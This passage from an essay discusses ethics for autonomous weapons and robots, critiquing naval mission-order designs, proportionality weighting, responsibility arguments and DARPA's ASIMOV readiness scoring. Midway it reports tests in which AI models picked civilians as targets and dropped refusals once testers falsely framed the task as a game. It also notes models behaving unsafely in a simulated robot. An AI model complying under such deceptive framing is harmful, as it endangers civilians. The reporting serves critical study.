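The naval approach is to add a rescue goal and a branch that leads to it, for cases such as a vessel receiving a distress call. This works and is consistent with the main thesis, because a new goal is still ordinary tasking. But a duty to rescue gives the robot something new to do, which refutes the narrower claim that ethics only limits action.

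A branch in the plan is less useful for deciding whether the wounded aboard can wait. The answer depends on their injuries and the enemy's strength, and the detour needed to find out would endanger them. An officer could order the robot never to turn back with urgent casualties aboard. This rule is predictable, but the robot will sometimes abandon people it could have saved. Alternatively, the robot could ask a person, if the communications link is working.

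### How much harm is too much?

Proportionality has no obvious threshold, so the naval group leaves it to people, but some researchers try to calculate it. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) compares two scenarios for an autonomous weapon. Each scenario has an average score for proportionality and another for force protection, which represents the military advantage of attacking.

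| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 15 | 4 |
| Scenario 2 | 8 | 10 |

If force protection has weight w and proportionality has weight 1 − w, the totals are

Scenario 1: 15w + 4(1 − w)

Scenario 2: 8w + 10(1 − w).

Using the weapon looks equally good in both scenarios when w = 6/13, or about 0.46. It looks better in scenario 1 when w is higher and in scenario 2 when w is lower. Akay and colleagues calculated w in three ways. Two methods use only the variation in simulated results and gave 0.54 and 0.50. The third also uses an expert's figures and gave 0.07, which reverses the ranking.

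Strangely, the third method gives an attribute more weight the further the expert's figures for it are from the simulation's. If the expert's figures for proportionality had matched the simulation's exactly, proportionality would have had no weight. The weights therefore measure how much the expert and the simulation disagree, not how much civilian lives matter.

Akay and colleagues have people approve the measures before the simulation and choose among the options afterwards, which is a reasonable way to explore many scenarios. They also suggest that a weapon could use the method on its own to decide whether to fire, even without an expert's figures. The method is not fit for that, because its answer depends too heavily on the choice of formula.

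### The cat on the vacuum cleaner

Scheutz's simplest example is a robot vacuum cleaner that has stopped. A cat jumps on top of it, the robot starts moving, and the frightened cat leaps off and sprains an ankle. The robot followed all its precautions, but none of them covered a cat sitting on top of it.

No list of branches can cover everything, so in the naval design the robot's default is to abort or flag the decision for its commanders when it meets a possible moral or legal restriction. The operator can also limit where the robot goes, which reduces surprises. But the default works only if the robot detects that something is wrong. The vacuum cleaner had no information that anything was wrong, so it would not have asked anyone about the cat.

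Moral reasoning would not have helped the vacuum cleaner either. Scheutz's list of open problems begins with how to detect a morally charged situation. His colleague Gordon Briggs stresses a related gap between giving the correct ethical answer and behaving correctly. A robot may answer that it must not pass 30 metres from a diver, then do so because its software treats the diver's echo as noise. The Claude models showed this gap when they answered safety questions well but behaved much less safely in a simulated robot.

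Learning makes the problem harder for every design. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) warns that weapons which adapt during use can act outside their predefined parameters, where existing rules and oversight work poorly. This supports fixed orders at the top level. It is also a reason not to allow learned behaviours lower down, as the group is willing to do, unless engineers freeze them before launch.

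### When the order itself is wrong

Suppose an officer orders a robot to attack a hospital ship and writes no constraint to protect it. The orders could be complete, consistent and within the vehicle's abilities, and so pass every check before launch. A human crew has one more safeguard, because sailors must refuse a manifestly unlawful order. The naval robot cannot refuse its orders, which is the most serious flaw in comparing it to a human crew.

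The best reply is to put some limits outside the officer's control. A navy could load every robot with a constraint protecting hospital ships and require a second authority to approve any change. The robot would then take its constraint branch no matter who gave the order. This handles the kinds of wrongful orders that somebody anticipated. For other kinds, a second person has to review the orders and be willing to object.

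Scheutz's group has studied robots that themselves object to orders, and found that people accept a robot's disobedience in the interest of the team's goal if the robot justifies it. In a demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz had a small humanoid robot refuse to walk off the edge of a table until a person promised to catch it. The refusal was sensible, but the robot had no way to check the promise.

Current AI models have a similar weakness. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026) described tests that gave models aerial and satellite pictures and asked them to pick out people and targets. The models usually did so and frequently chose civilians as targets. Models that refused complied when the testers falsely presented the task as a game. A refusal that depends on the requester's honesty gives little protection against a bad order, so on this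 evidence a general model would be a poor substitute for a fixed limit and a second reviewer.

### Two rules and no supervisor

In another of Scheutz's examples, a care robot looks after a person who wakes in severe pain and asks for medication that would be harmless. The robot has to reduce pain, but it also has to consult a remote supervisor before giving any drug, and the connection is down.

A branch in the mission plan can handle this conflict. The supervisor could authorise one dose of a listed drug if nobody answers within ten minutes, just as naval orders already give some permissions in advance. Scheutz is right that a human carer might manage without such a rule, by judging the pain and justifying the decision afterwards, but a robot needs somebody to have anticipated the broken connection.

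His second example leaves no time for a call. A child runs in front of a self-driving car, which can avoid the child only by hitting a parked car with a person inside. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that such "trolley problems" are not meant to have a right answer and add nothing new to the programming of vehicles. That is a good reason not to design a whole robot around them, but the car will still act in some way. If its default is to brake and stay in its lane, its designers have in effect chosen in advance and should be ready to defend that choice.

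### Who answers for the robot?

In several of these cases a person makes the final judgement, which the naval group considers a strength. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that there may be no such person when a weapon is fully autonomous. Suppose the weapon attacks soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned of mistakes, and they do not control what it chooses later. Its commander did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, and so concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

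Brutzman and colleagues reply that their robots are only semi-autonomous and that commanders are already responsible for forces they cannot see. The group later added a comparison with vicarious liability, under which an employer is responsible for what employees do wrong at work. Operators are responsible for outcomes they could foresee and prevent. If a robot fails at a task its makers said it could do reliably, the manufacturer or programmer is responsible instead.

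These legal comparisons are loose. In international criminal law, command responsibility applies to commanders who fail to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. A robot has no criminal intent, so it commits no crime for which the commander could share the blame. Courts use vicarious liability mainly to decide who pays compensation rather than who is guilty.

A simpler and better argument is that launching the robot is the officer's own act. An officer who fires artillery cannot predict where each shell will land, but knows how far shells tend to scatter and is responsible for firing near a village. Likewise, an officer who launches a weapon with a known error rate is responsible for accepting that risk. Some deaths may still not be a crime by anyone, as with accidents involving ordinary weapons.

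The argument holds only if the risk is known. An officer can fairly be held responsible for mission orders with 15 table entries and a tested sonar, but much less fairly for a weapon that learns during the mission. Sparrow's objection is therefore weak against the top level of the naval design and stronger against learned software below it. Horowitz and Kahn make a related point in *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* (Council on Foreign Relations, October 2026), where they say they want lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous.

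*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes autonomy in philosophy, where it is a basis for responsibility and personhood, from autonomy in robotics, where it means only that a machine works to some degree without human control. Autonomy in the robotics sense need not raise any question of responsibility. A robot that steers itself for twelve hours is autonomous in this sense, so its independence does not by itself relieve anyone of responsibility.

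Supporters of autonomous weapons often focus on outcomes rather than responsibility. Arkin argues that if a robot can make lethal decisions more reliably than people, it would be unethical not to use it. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* similarly expects experienced operators and suitable controls to make the use of force more ethical. Both may be right about the number of deaths, but neither shows who is responsible for the deaths that still occur.

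### The ASIMOV programme and readiness levels

Officers can accept a risk responsibly only if somebody has measured it. The US defence research agency DARPA is trying to develop such measurements through Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a programme unrelated to Google DeepMind's benchmark of the same name. The programme aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform it (DARPA, 2024). Seven research teams have contracts, but they do not build weapons or design weapons software.

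The programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". Keller reports in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* that the programme has two phases and lasts 24 months. DARPA announced the contracts in December 2024, so the programme should be close to finishing. Keller compares the planned benchmark to technology readiness levels, a widely used scale from the 1970s.

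Older readiness measures miss several problems with AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a mechanical system usually fails in predictable, repeatable ways, while an AI system may work very well on familiar data and then fail in a new setting. The paper recommends also assessing the training data and whether users understand the system's limits.

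Arkin, Wagner and two engineers at Lockheed Martin propose a scale that rates weapons separately on law and on ethics beyond the law. A weapon receives a number, and possibly letters, for each of the Pentagon's five principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The proposed use is illegal |
| 1 | The weapon meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it |
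| Higher numbers | The weapon improves on that minimum by increasing percentages |
| A | It applies double intention |
| B | It upholds military honour |
| C | It offers assurance about whether the war itself is just |
| D | It can reason about context to help people with difficult choices |

Under double effect, an attacker may accept civilian deaths as a side effect. The philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention also requires the attacker to try to minimise those deaths and to accept the sacrifices this involves. A robot with naval mission orders could earn a 1 by staying within legal limits, but to earn an A it would have to look for a less harmful way to do the job, as Arkin's governor does when it tests different release positions.

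Keeping the letters separate is sensible because it prevents good conduct in one respect from offsetting an illegal act. The numbers are harder to interpret because legality is normally a threshold, and it is unclear what it would mean for a weapon to be 20% more legal than the minimum. The letters omit one of the four concerns that Arkin and colleagues discuss, whether an attack will turn the population into future enemies. Arkin and colleagues illustrate the method with the convoy scenario from the 2009 governor, but report no scores for any weapon.

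### A drone that found its targets and ignored bystanders

Another ASIMOV team, led by the US software company Kitware under a $3.9 million contract (Kitware, 2024), has published test results. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the Pentagon's five principles down into 135 things that a simulator can observe, such as whether a drone detects a particular vehicle. Each has an ethical difficulty from 0 to 100. The drone passes or fails each one, and the results combine into a readiness score and a confidence figure, which is the share of tests passed.

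A group's score is the lowest difficulty among the tests that the drone passes. Their worked example has three tests.

| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 80 | Difficulty 50 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 67% |

Failing the easiest test raises the score from 30 to 50. A drone that failed it every time would outscore a drone that passed every test. Diller and colleagues report the confidence figure alongside the score to reveal such failures, but a commander who looked only at the score would choose the worse drone.

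"Ethical difficulty" can also be a misleading name. For detecting vehicles, it depends on the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude, so it measures how hard the vehicles are to see. By the same measure, a clear view of an armed child would count as easy. The easiest factor sets the level, so thick fog on a dry day counts as difficulty 10. This rule prevents the test from certifying too much.

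Diller and colleagues tested a simulated drone that searched for military equipment, such as a mobile radar, and marked what it found. Across 215 configurations, it recognised enemies, civilians and objects well and usually completed its mission. But it often marked targets near bystanders when it should have held back, even in easy conditions. The researchers conclude that it should not operate where civilians are likely to be present.

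This result offers some support for the naval thesis. The drone could already recognise civilians, but the conditions for engaging a target covered only how certain the identification was, how many angles the drone had seen the target from and whether the label stayed the same between frames. An ordinary constraint, such as "mark no target within 200 metres of a civilian", might fix much of the problem without moral reasoning. A person would still have to choose the distance, and a larger distance would leave more targets unmarked.
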